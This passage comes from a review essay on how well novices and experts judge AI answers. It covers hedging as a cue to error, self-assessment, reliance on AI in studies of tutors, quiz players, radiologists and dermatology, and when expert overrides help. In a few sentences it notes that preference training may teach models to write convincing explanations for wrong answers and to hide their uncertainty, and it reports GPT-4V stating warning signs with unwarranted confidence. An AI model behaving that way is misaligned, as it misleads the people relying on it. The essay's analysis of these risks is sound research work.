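If a model hesitates more when it is wrong, a novice who trusts hesitant answers less is using real evidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted all the others would accept 88.9% of the right answers but also 75.3% of the wrong ones. Without checking anything, this reader would achieve a d′ of 0.54, about the same as the 0.57 for people who saw the full trace in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

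*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in wrong reasoning than in right. But hesitation doesn't always mean that a model is undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after a model had settled on its answer as before. Not all readers treat hesitation as a warning. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants became more doubtful when they saw a model check itself repeatedly, while most said that their trust depended on how well they understood the trace.

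Length can also be a sign of error. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces that a small model produced on competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell sharply as traces got longer. Someone who took length as a sign of careful work would have put more trust in the less accurate traces. Hard problems probably lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so length may be little help in choosing between two traces for the same problem. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contradicted themselves more.

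Developers could make tone more informative by matching it to the model's confidence. In the bird experiment, 31 of the 136 participants said they wanted this. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this matching by keeping only the ratings from cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the models' ordinary explanations did.

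However, people's own answers did not improve. A novice can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing which answer is right. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. An expert who got the same warning could work out the answer, so an honest signal of doubt might improve experts' final answers more than novices'.

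A cue is also useful only while it tracks accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues note that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations and that developers train models on people's preferences, which may teach models to write convincing explanations even for wrong answers. If people also prefer confident answers, the same training could remove the hesitation that now helps them spot some wrong ones.

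## Judging one's own ability to judge

A reader who can't rely on an AI's tone could still do well by judging the answers they can check and passing the rest to someone else. To do that, they need to know which answers they can check. Psychologists call this kind of self-knowledge *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking.

Suppose an evaluator has to judge 100 AI answers. They are right 90% of the time on the 60 answers they know enough to judge and 50% of the time on the other 40, so they judge 54 + 20 = 74 answers correctly. An expert who is right 95% of the time can take 40 of the answers. If the evaluator passes on the 40 they can't judge, the total rises to 54 + 38 = 92. If they pass on 40 at random, it rises only to about 82.

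Picking the right 40 is hard because spotting an error often takes the same knowledge as noticing that one might miss it. Someone who reads the false proof about primes without thinking of the counterexample, 9, misses the error and has no reason to suspect that they did, much like the learners who checked the statistics chatbot only when it contradicted what they believed. But people sometimes know that they can't judge something, such as a translation into Chinese when they can't read Chinese.

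### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to recognise that they lack it. They gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd, while those in the top quarter tended to place themselves too low. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) notes that people whom Kruger and Dunning trained in the skill then overestimated themselves less, which fits the idea that lack of skill had caused the overestimation.

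Critics have pointed out that the pattern could arise in two other ways. One is *regression to the mean*. Test scores depend partly on luck, so if everyone in a group gets 10 questions out of 20 right on average, and knows it, some will still score 7 on a given day and others 13. Those who score 7 will seem to overestimate themselves by 3, and those who score 13 will seem to underestimate themselves by 3, although they all know their own ability perfectly.

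The other is a general tendency to rate oneself above average. If everyone claims to be at the 65th percentile, people actually at the 12th overestimate by 53 points and people at the 88th underestimate by 23. The stronger group looks more accurate, but it has no more insight than the weaker one.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that allows for luck in test scores and for a general tendency to overestimate. They applied it to Jansen and colleagues' results from 3,543 people who took a logic test without AI. People's estimates still rose less steeply than their skill did, so weaker people overestimated themselves more. But the model assumes that estimates follow skill equally closely for everyone in a group, so it can't show whether weaker people have less insight than stronger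 ones. Jansen and colleagues' own analysis supports the original claim more directly. They concluded that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about whether their answers are right.

The finding that people who do badly usually don't realise how badly they did has held up better than any one explanation of it. The finding also matters more than the explanation to someone deciding whether novices can be left to check AI answers.

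### Overconfidence and reliance on AI

He and colleagues tested whether people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. They gave 249 crowdworkers two batches of six multiple-choice logic questions. People answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, people estimated how many of their six final answers were right. The table shows results for the first batch.

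| | Underestimated themselves | Estimated correctly | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. That would explain why this group accepted so little correct advice (RAIR), but not why it also had the lowest RSR, since people who overrate their own answers should also keep the correct ones.

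Regression to the mean could explain both results. He et al. used the same six questions to sort people into groups and to measure their reliance. Anyone who happened to reject right advice and accept wrong advice on those questions got a low score, which made them more likely to count as overestimating themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that overconfidence causes under-reliance.

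Between the batches, about half the participants took a tutorial meant to correct how they judged their own ability. It had four questions, and after each mistake it gave the right answer and explained why the participant's choice was wrong. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance on the AI did not improve overall. People who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51% of answers right, which could be chance, and people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

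He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned that they were better than they had thought, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes, and so relied on it too little. But a group selected partly for unusually high scores will tend to score lower next time, with or without a tutorial. The improvement in self-assessment has a similar problem, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those people could only have got worse. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no clear difference in accuracy or reliance on the second batch.

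### Higher scores without better self-knowledge

Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge their own work when an AI helps them. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

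The second study added a group without AI and promised people a bonus for accurate estimates. It had 452 participants, 245 of them with ChatGPT.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right (out of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| People's own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |

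This comparison doesn't support the title of Aalto University's news page about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People overestimated their scores by nearly 4 questions with or without AI. ChatGPT raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount, and left them equally poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Results may differ on other tasks. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people making diagnostic decisions were best calibrated when they had no support.

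Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared among people who used ChatGPT, meaning that their estimates of their own performance rose about as steeply as their skill. This is probably because they differed less in skill, not because the weaker participants gained insight. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and most people who used it scored close to that. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware.

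People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20).

### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand explanations, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying.

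Displayed reasoning could produce the same illusion. For example, a reader may accept the short, true claim that any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide 147, but might be unable to explain why if asked. People judge their own understanding partly by how easily a text reads, so a clear explanation can make them more confident in their ability to judge the answer without improving that ability.

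The doctoral dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports experiments with explanations by analogy and with a system that explained its advice in conversation. Based on these experiments, it suggests that both may create an illusion of understanding that leads people to over-rely on AI.

### Experts and novices analysing data with AI

People can normally learn something about their own competence from the work they produce. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that AI weakens this evidence, because a novice using it can produce work that looks like an expert's.

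Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with an AI agent to write the code. They classified 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices, using a questionnaire about data science skills and experience.

The data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent tended to make a serious mistake, such as labeling employees as likely to leave if they worked long hours, then training a model to predict that label from their working hours. Such a model seems more than 90% accurate but gives no information about who will leave.

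| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks with working code from start to finish | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for sound method | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete on average. Experts did better on questions about their own work, such as which variables their model used, but three of the eight scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One handed the whole task to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result.

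With so few people, even the 29-point gap in understanding could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies. Understanding was more closely related to how much of the work people kept for themselves (a correlation of 0.73). People who kept more also finished less. The seven who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others.

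Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had the circular label, and none of the people responsible, including four experts, noticed. People's confidence in their results did not predict the quality of their notebooks. Those who had trusted AI more before they started were more confident (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better.

### Unaware of the problem, or aware and stuck

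One of the novices, a designer, knew that she couldn't judge the agent's work. "There is so much that I don't know!" she said. She felt uncomfortable asking the AI to do the task but said she needed to. As she read the output, she said she couldn't pick out problems in it. She handed in a notebook that was 63% complete and afterwards rated her confidence in it 1 out of 5.

She and the people who confidently submitted circular models all had work they hadn't properly checked, but they need different help. Warning her that AI makes mistakes, or that she might be overconfident, would tell her nothing new. Giving the others an expert to consult might not help much, because they saw no reason to ask.

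People who don't realise that they can't judge an AI's reasoning need evidence about their own ability. An interface could ask them to explain a key step in their own words before they accept an answer, which might reveal that they understand it less well than they thought. It could also show them how often their earlier judgments were right, although the tutorial by He and colleagues suggests that better self-assessment won't necessarily help people rely on AI more appropriately.

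Seeing how an AI's approach differs from one's own can also help. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of flats. For each flat, the agents could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction first. Some agents first studied charts of how the AI generally weighed features such as floor space.

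Without the charts, agents expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but managed only 11%. Those who saw the charts expected 44% and managed 14%. They left 54% of the flats to the AI, compared with 41% for agents without the charts, and their average error across all flats was about €184,000 rather than €335,000. They would have done even better by leaving every flat to the AI, whose average error was about €114,000.

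Anything that made such overconfident people less confident would have improved their calibration. But a second experiment, in which 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, provides some evidence of real insight. The charts lowered people's confidence more on loans that were hard to predict (by 6.5 points) than on easier ones (by 3.6 points). The benefit appeared mainly when the AI's approach differed from people's own, so a novice with no view of what makes a borrower reliable might not benefit. The charts also described the AI's general approach, and reasoning about a single case may not have the same effect.

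People who know they can't judge an answer need an alternative to accepting it. They could pass it to an expert, have a tool such as Lean check it, or mark it as unchecked so that nobody later mistakes it for approved work. Most of the experiments described so far offered no such option. People in the entrance-exam experiment, for example, had to accept or reject the AI's answer even when they said they couldn't solve the problem.

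An evaluator can also learn enough to judge the answer, but this is slow. A second designer in the study by Ma and colleagues spent the session asking the agent questions about the method. He produced almost nothing, and afterwards he couldn't recall the details of its answers.

Letting the AI decide which cases people should handle may work better. In an image-classification experiment reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI. An earlier version, *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2019), attributes people's poor choices to their inability to assess their own skill, not to dislike of the AI. Letting the AI choose avoids that problem, but it helps only if the AI can tell which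 cases it is likely to get wrong and the people who receive them can do better.

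## What experts lose: rejected good advice and neglected knowledge of their own

Passing hard cases to an expert helps only if the expert uses the AI's advice well. Overconfident experts will reject correct advice. Experts can also be so impressed by a convincing explanation that they ignore a relevant fact they know and the AI doesn't.

### Tutors who rejected good advice

*AI Knows Best?* compared 47 trained tutors with 48 novices hired through Prolific. Both groups judged whether tutors' messages to a student were effective praise, which should be specific and credit the student's effort, so "good job" would not qualify. Everyone judged 20 messages in each of five formats. One format had no AI. The other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasoning, with highlighting of the parts of the message that met the standard, or with both reasoning and highlighting. The researchers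 chose the messages so that the verdict was right 80% of the time.

The table averages the two formats without written reasoning and the two with it.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no written reasoning | 20.4% | 65.7% | 0.42 | −0.62 |
| Tutors, written reasoning | 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.38 | −0.81 |
| Novices, no written reasoning | 11.7% | 77.4% | 0.44 | −0.97 |
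| Novices, written reasoning | 9.9% | 81.8% | 0.38 | −1.10 |

Written reasoning reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no detectable effect on either. The reasoning made people readier to accept any verdict (acceptance bias, c, became more negative) without helping them see which were right (discrimination, d′, hardly changed). It seems to have swayed the tutors at least as much as the novices, though the paper doesn't test that comparison. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without a detectable rise in over-reliance.

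Tutors and novices were also about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The tutors accepted fewer of both, which lowered their score because the AI was usually right. Across the four formats with AI, tutors got 71.6% of the messages right and novices got 75.5%, while someone who accepted every verdict would have got 80%.

The novices' lead depends on most of the advice being good. If both groups kept the same habits with a worse AI, the tutors would overtake the novices once its accuracy fell below about 58%. At 50% accuracy, the tutors would score about 56% and the novices 55%. In practice, people who saw the AI fail that often would probably trust it less.

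These tutors may not have been experts at the task. Working alone, they judged 69.6% of the messages correctly, while the novices judged 71.4% correctly. Everyone had just completed a training module on effective praise, which may have closed any gap between the groups. The tutors therefore held on to their own judgment more firmly than the novices did, even though it was no more accurate. The paper concludes that novices gained more from the AI, but the difference in gains (about 4 points versus 2) could easily be due to chance.

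### Confidence, correct or not

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and identifies people's belief in their own competence as the main reason experts discount advice. Research on overconfidence shows that this belief can be wrong, so people who only think they are experts can also rely too little on advice.

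Wolczynski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Participants never learned whether their decisions were right. Although the AI's advice was always appropriate, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about finance accepted less and less of it as the series went on. The researchers attributed the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendation with one's own view.

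When the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions, and people knew that it advised selectively, those who rated their own knowledge as high accepted more of the advice they received. Those who rated their knowledge as low tended to accept less. Showing experts fewer recommendations might therefore reduce their under-reliance more than explaining each recommendation better, although the experts here were self-rated and not necessarily professionals.

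Professionals are sometimes right to reject advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Rejection rates can't show which explanation is correct without a reliable record of which patients had clots.

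### Quiz players with two AI teammates

Quiz questions have known answers, so researchers can tell which rejections were mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two tournaments for 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and drafted AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one team correctly said nitrogen. The team kept that answer after one AI agreed and the other made an arithmetic error and said carbon with 93% confidence.

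With this help, the players' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take a right answer from an AI, and that wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right.

Both rates look low partly because of how the researchers counted. They counted a team as missing a chance only if it kept its original wrong answer, not if it switched to a different wrong one. The base for the 1.7% seems to include many cases in which both AIs agreed with the team's right answer, so nothing could have misled it. Without those cases, the rate is around 4%, which removes most of the evidence that these experts rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

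The results also depended on the players' confidence, which the averages don't show. The table covers cases where the team's first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one.

| | Cases | Share in which the team kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Team unsure of its answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident in its answer | 178 | 16.9% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 967 | 2.0% |
| One AI agreed with the team | 31 | 64.5% |

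Most of the time, the players weren't confident in an answer of their own and readily took the AI's. When they were confident, they were about 15 times as likely to miss a correct answer from an AI. If one of the AIs repeated their mistake, they usually stuck with it, and those 31 cases account for about half of all the misses. It can be reasonable to trust an answer that an AI has reached independently, but a person and an AI may make the same mistake because the question is misleading, and then their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

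The AIs' explanations seem to have mattered less than whether the AIs agreed. An experienced quiz player watched recordings of the teams and noted the reasons they gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and the explanations for 4.4%. Teams did abandon wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation included specific clues from the question, which players can check quickly. However, every team saw explanations, so the study can't show how the players would have done without them.

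Teams that were better at quizzes were not necessarily better at using AI. One of the strongest teams relied on it too little, and teams of middling skill best balanced the risk of missing its good advice against the risk of being misled by its bad advice.

### Data scientists who distrusted the explanation

Experts may reject an explanation as well as the advice it supports. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The participants had charts from SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each feature, such as age or ticket class, contributed to a prediction.

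The novices based their understanding on the charts. They read the charts closely, returned to them before answering questions and described them as more accurate than their own intuition. One novice wrongly concluded from a chart that men had been more likely to survive than women, then took an individual case as confirmation. Another correctly read from the charts that women had been more likely to survive.

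The experts formed their own hypotheses about the data first. They looked at one or two charts, skimmed the rest and often wrote their own code to check a point. Some of their doubts were reasonable, such as those about how the tool calculated its numbers. But several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had correctly revealed these problems. An expert who dismisses an explanation because it looks strange can therefore miss a real fault in the data or the model.

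On ten questions about the model and data, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The gap is smaller than its standard error, and the questions favoured people who had studied the charts. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7. The study also defined expertise generously, since all the participants were aged 21 to 30 and the researchers classified them mainly by a test of AI literacy. It is more useful for its account of how the two groups worked.

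### Facts that the AI never had

Experts often know things about a case that an AI does not. A doctor has met the patient, and a manager has interviewed the applicant. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such private knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 people recruited on Prolific acted as hiring managers. Each applicant had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula used all three to determine whether hiring the applicant was the right decision. Personality fit counted most, with a weight of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

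For the first 20 applicants, people saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI still didn't have this information, and retrained them on ten past decisions that included fit scores. For every applicant, people decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final, and got no feedback during the task.

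One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of argument. In one example, the AI advised against an applicant with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3 because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. That was a fair inference from the information the AI had, but only the human could know whether the earlier applicant had a poor personality score and this one an excellent score.

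| | Fall in agreement with the AI once people saw personality fit | Rise in accuracy once people saw personality fit |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 11.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 8.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 9.0 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the new fact, and all three became less willing to follow an AI that lacked it. But people who saw the AI's reasoning moved away from the AI less and gained less accuracy. These people had already made a decision with the personality score in front of them, so they can't have overlooked it. The reasoning seems to have led some of them to abandon their earlier judgment.

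The title's claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge is a little strong. Reasoning had slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 applicants, when people and the AI had the same facts and the AI was the better judge. The later rise in accuracy was therefore smaller partly because people who saw reasoning started higher, and it doesn't prove that they ended up less accurate than people who saw none. Even by the paper's own measure, people who saw extensive reasoning kept more than four fifths of the benefit of their private knowledge.

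The reasoning was also more one-sided than a real trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's full output as three reasons "that support the final decision", or cut it down to a single argument with a clear verdict. The researchers suggest in the paper's introduction that raw reasoning might help people because it contains doubts and self-corrections, but this editing would have removed most of them, so the result applies best to polished summaries.

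The participants were not experts. More than half had some hiring experience, but the task used invented scores and a formula, so this would hardly have helped. The paper suggests that real experts might resist the AI's reasoning because they trust their own knowledge more, or might find it more persuasive if it used the technical language of their field. The tutors' results are compatible with both, since tutors rejected more advice than novices did but accepted more of it when they saw reasoning.

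The question matters most for experts because knowledge the AI lacks may be all they can add. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

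Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight (under-reliance), and they treated the AI as an independent second opinion even though its predictions were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI reports a raised probability because of the same shadow, a radiologist who adds the two together counts the shadow twice. The AI gave only probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how seeing its reasoning would have affected the radiologists. An explanation that pointed to the shadow could have warned them about the overlap, and one that never mentioned the patient's history could have shown that the AI hadn't taken it into account. But the people in the hiring experiment knew exactly what information the AI lacked, and seeing its reasoning still drew them towards its answer.

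### When an expert improves on a more accurate AI

If an AI is more accurate than an expert, the expert can still improve on it by overriding it in the right cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when this happens for yes-or-no decisions. Assume that the expert never abandons an answer that they and the AI share. The final decisions then differ from the AI's only where the expert overrides it, so:

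improvement on the AI = (overrides where the AI was wrong) − (overrides where the AI was right)

An expert therefore adds something only if more than half of their overrides are correct. Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven sets of diagnoses, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in four of the sets, all of which used simulated AIs. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

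| | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 41% |
| Bleeding in the bowel | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 34% |

In all four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones, so the clinicians would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. They went wrong mainly by rejecting good advice. When they were mistaken and the AI was right, they switched at most 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the overall result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But these clinicians kept at least 84% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, which suggests they were not giving in to it.

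In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 10% of judges were more accurate than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The other 90% were less accurate than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. An average over all the judges would have hidden the more accurate 10%, so an organisation that wants useful overrides may need to check each person's record.

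The quiz teams also outperformed AI partners that were more accurate than the teams were alone. Picking one of a team's two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised that to 77.6%, and the teams scored higher still. They had advantages that the clinicians lacked. The question writers had deliberately mixed topics that are hard for AI with topics that are hard for people, so the teams and the AIs often failed on different questions. The teams could also choose between two AI answers, and recognising the right answer takes less knowledge of a subject than producing it.

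As AI improves, it gets harder for an expert's overrides to do more good than harm. Suppose an expert catches 80% of an AI's errors, far more than the tutors did. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the expert makes 16 useful overrides in every 100 cases, and does more harm than good only by rejecting more than a fifth of the right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expert makes only 4 useful overrides, and rejecting more than about 4% of the right answers does more harm than good.

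Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model of people who double-count shared evidence. When an expert and an AI draw on mostly different information, the two together can beat either alone. When their information overlaps heavily, the expert does worse with the AI's advice than without it, so it is best to use either the expert or the AI alone. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best in both cases.

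## Medical diagnosis: lay people, students, general doctors and specialists

People's training and what they see beside an AI's answer may affect whether they do more good than harm by overriding it. Medicine is a good field for studying this because researchers can recruit people at every stage, from no training to decades of specialist practice. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues covers three of these stages, with 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care doctors. It appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The published figures for lay people that Columbia DBMI quotes match those in the preprint.

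### Lay people looking at moles

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three explained the diagnosis with either a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, three similar pictures with the same label, or a few reasons that GPT-4V wrote to justify it.

Lay people correctly classified 69.7% of the pictures as melanomas or harmless moles on their own, and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each display.

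| | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding written reasons to the diagnosis made both the gain and the loss about 50% larger. We would expect this if reasons make people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it is right. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the wider gap between the gain and the loss is (p = 0.03).

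Lay people still did best overall with written reasons, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 pictures. If they reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, those who saw reasons would do worse than people judging alone once its accuracy fell below about 61%. Below about 58%, they would also do worse than people who saw only the diagnosis.

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points with the AI's help. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did little to help people spot cancers. Average accuracy hides this difference because it counts both mistakes equally, even though missing a melanoma is much worse for a patient than an unnecessary appointment.

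Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read written reasons improved by about 11 points more than those who saw heat maps and about 9 points more than those who saw similar pictures. Lay readers apparently didn't need good reasons to be convinced. Zewe reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

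Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented a warning sign. More often, it mentioned signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Its instructions were to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else, so its reasons contained no doubts. This may have made them more convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have made the tone more confident. A model that also mentioned evidence against its diagnosis might mislead fewer people.

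### Primary care doctors naming a disease

The doctors had practiced for six years on average. They looked at photographs of skin and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that appears in the skin. Other common conditions were mixed in so that the doctors could not just choose among these four.

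Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the pictures of the four main conditions, and their three diagnoses included the right one for 16.1%. The next table shows how many points they gained with each display.

| | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar pictures | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

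Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction and that written reasons helped them least. On first diagnoses, the prediction alone led written reasons by 8.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons. When any of the three diagnoses could count, doctors with heat maps improved most. Written reasons came last on both measures, so they may well have been less useful to doctors, but the study is too small to establish this.

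The study's best-known claim is that doctors resist an AI's mistakes, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall". When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.1 points, depending on the display. But they had few right answers to lose. Each doctor saw only two or three pictures that the AI got wrong. If half of the doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, they would have had only about 20 right answers between them on those pictures, or about five for each display.

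Accuracy also can't detect most of the ways the doctors could have followed bad advice. Suppose a doctor first writes "ringworm" for a case of Lyme disease, then changes it to "eczema" because the AI suggests it. The doctor has followed bad advice, but their accuracy hasn't changed because both answers are wrong. Since nearly nine in ten of the doctors' first answers were wrong, changes like this could have been common. To find out, researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, rather than measure accuracy as Xu and colleagues do.

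The doctors were also reluctant to accept the AI's correct diagnoses. The AI was right on 8 out of 10 pictures of the four main conditions, so a doctor who always copied it would have scored 80%, but the doctors' top diagnoses were right 33% of the time with its help. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they moved its diagnosis to the top of their list in about three cases out of ten, by a rough calculation. They often put it second or third instead, which is a reasonable way to express doubt. A general reluctance to follow advice would also have protected them from some bad advice.

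Written reasons seemed to improve the match between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written reasons, but the reported p-value implies that the second figure comes from only about 26 doctors. The measure also seems to compare doctors with one another. If so, it shows that more accurate doctors tended to be more confident, but not whether any of them knew which of their own diagnoses were wrong. Written reasons raised the doctors' confidence by 3.5 points, more than any other display, even though they raised accuracy least.

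### Medical students on the doctors' task

Xu and colleagues report that medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of people who were deferential (wrong every time the AI was wrong) was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

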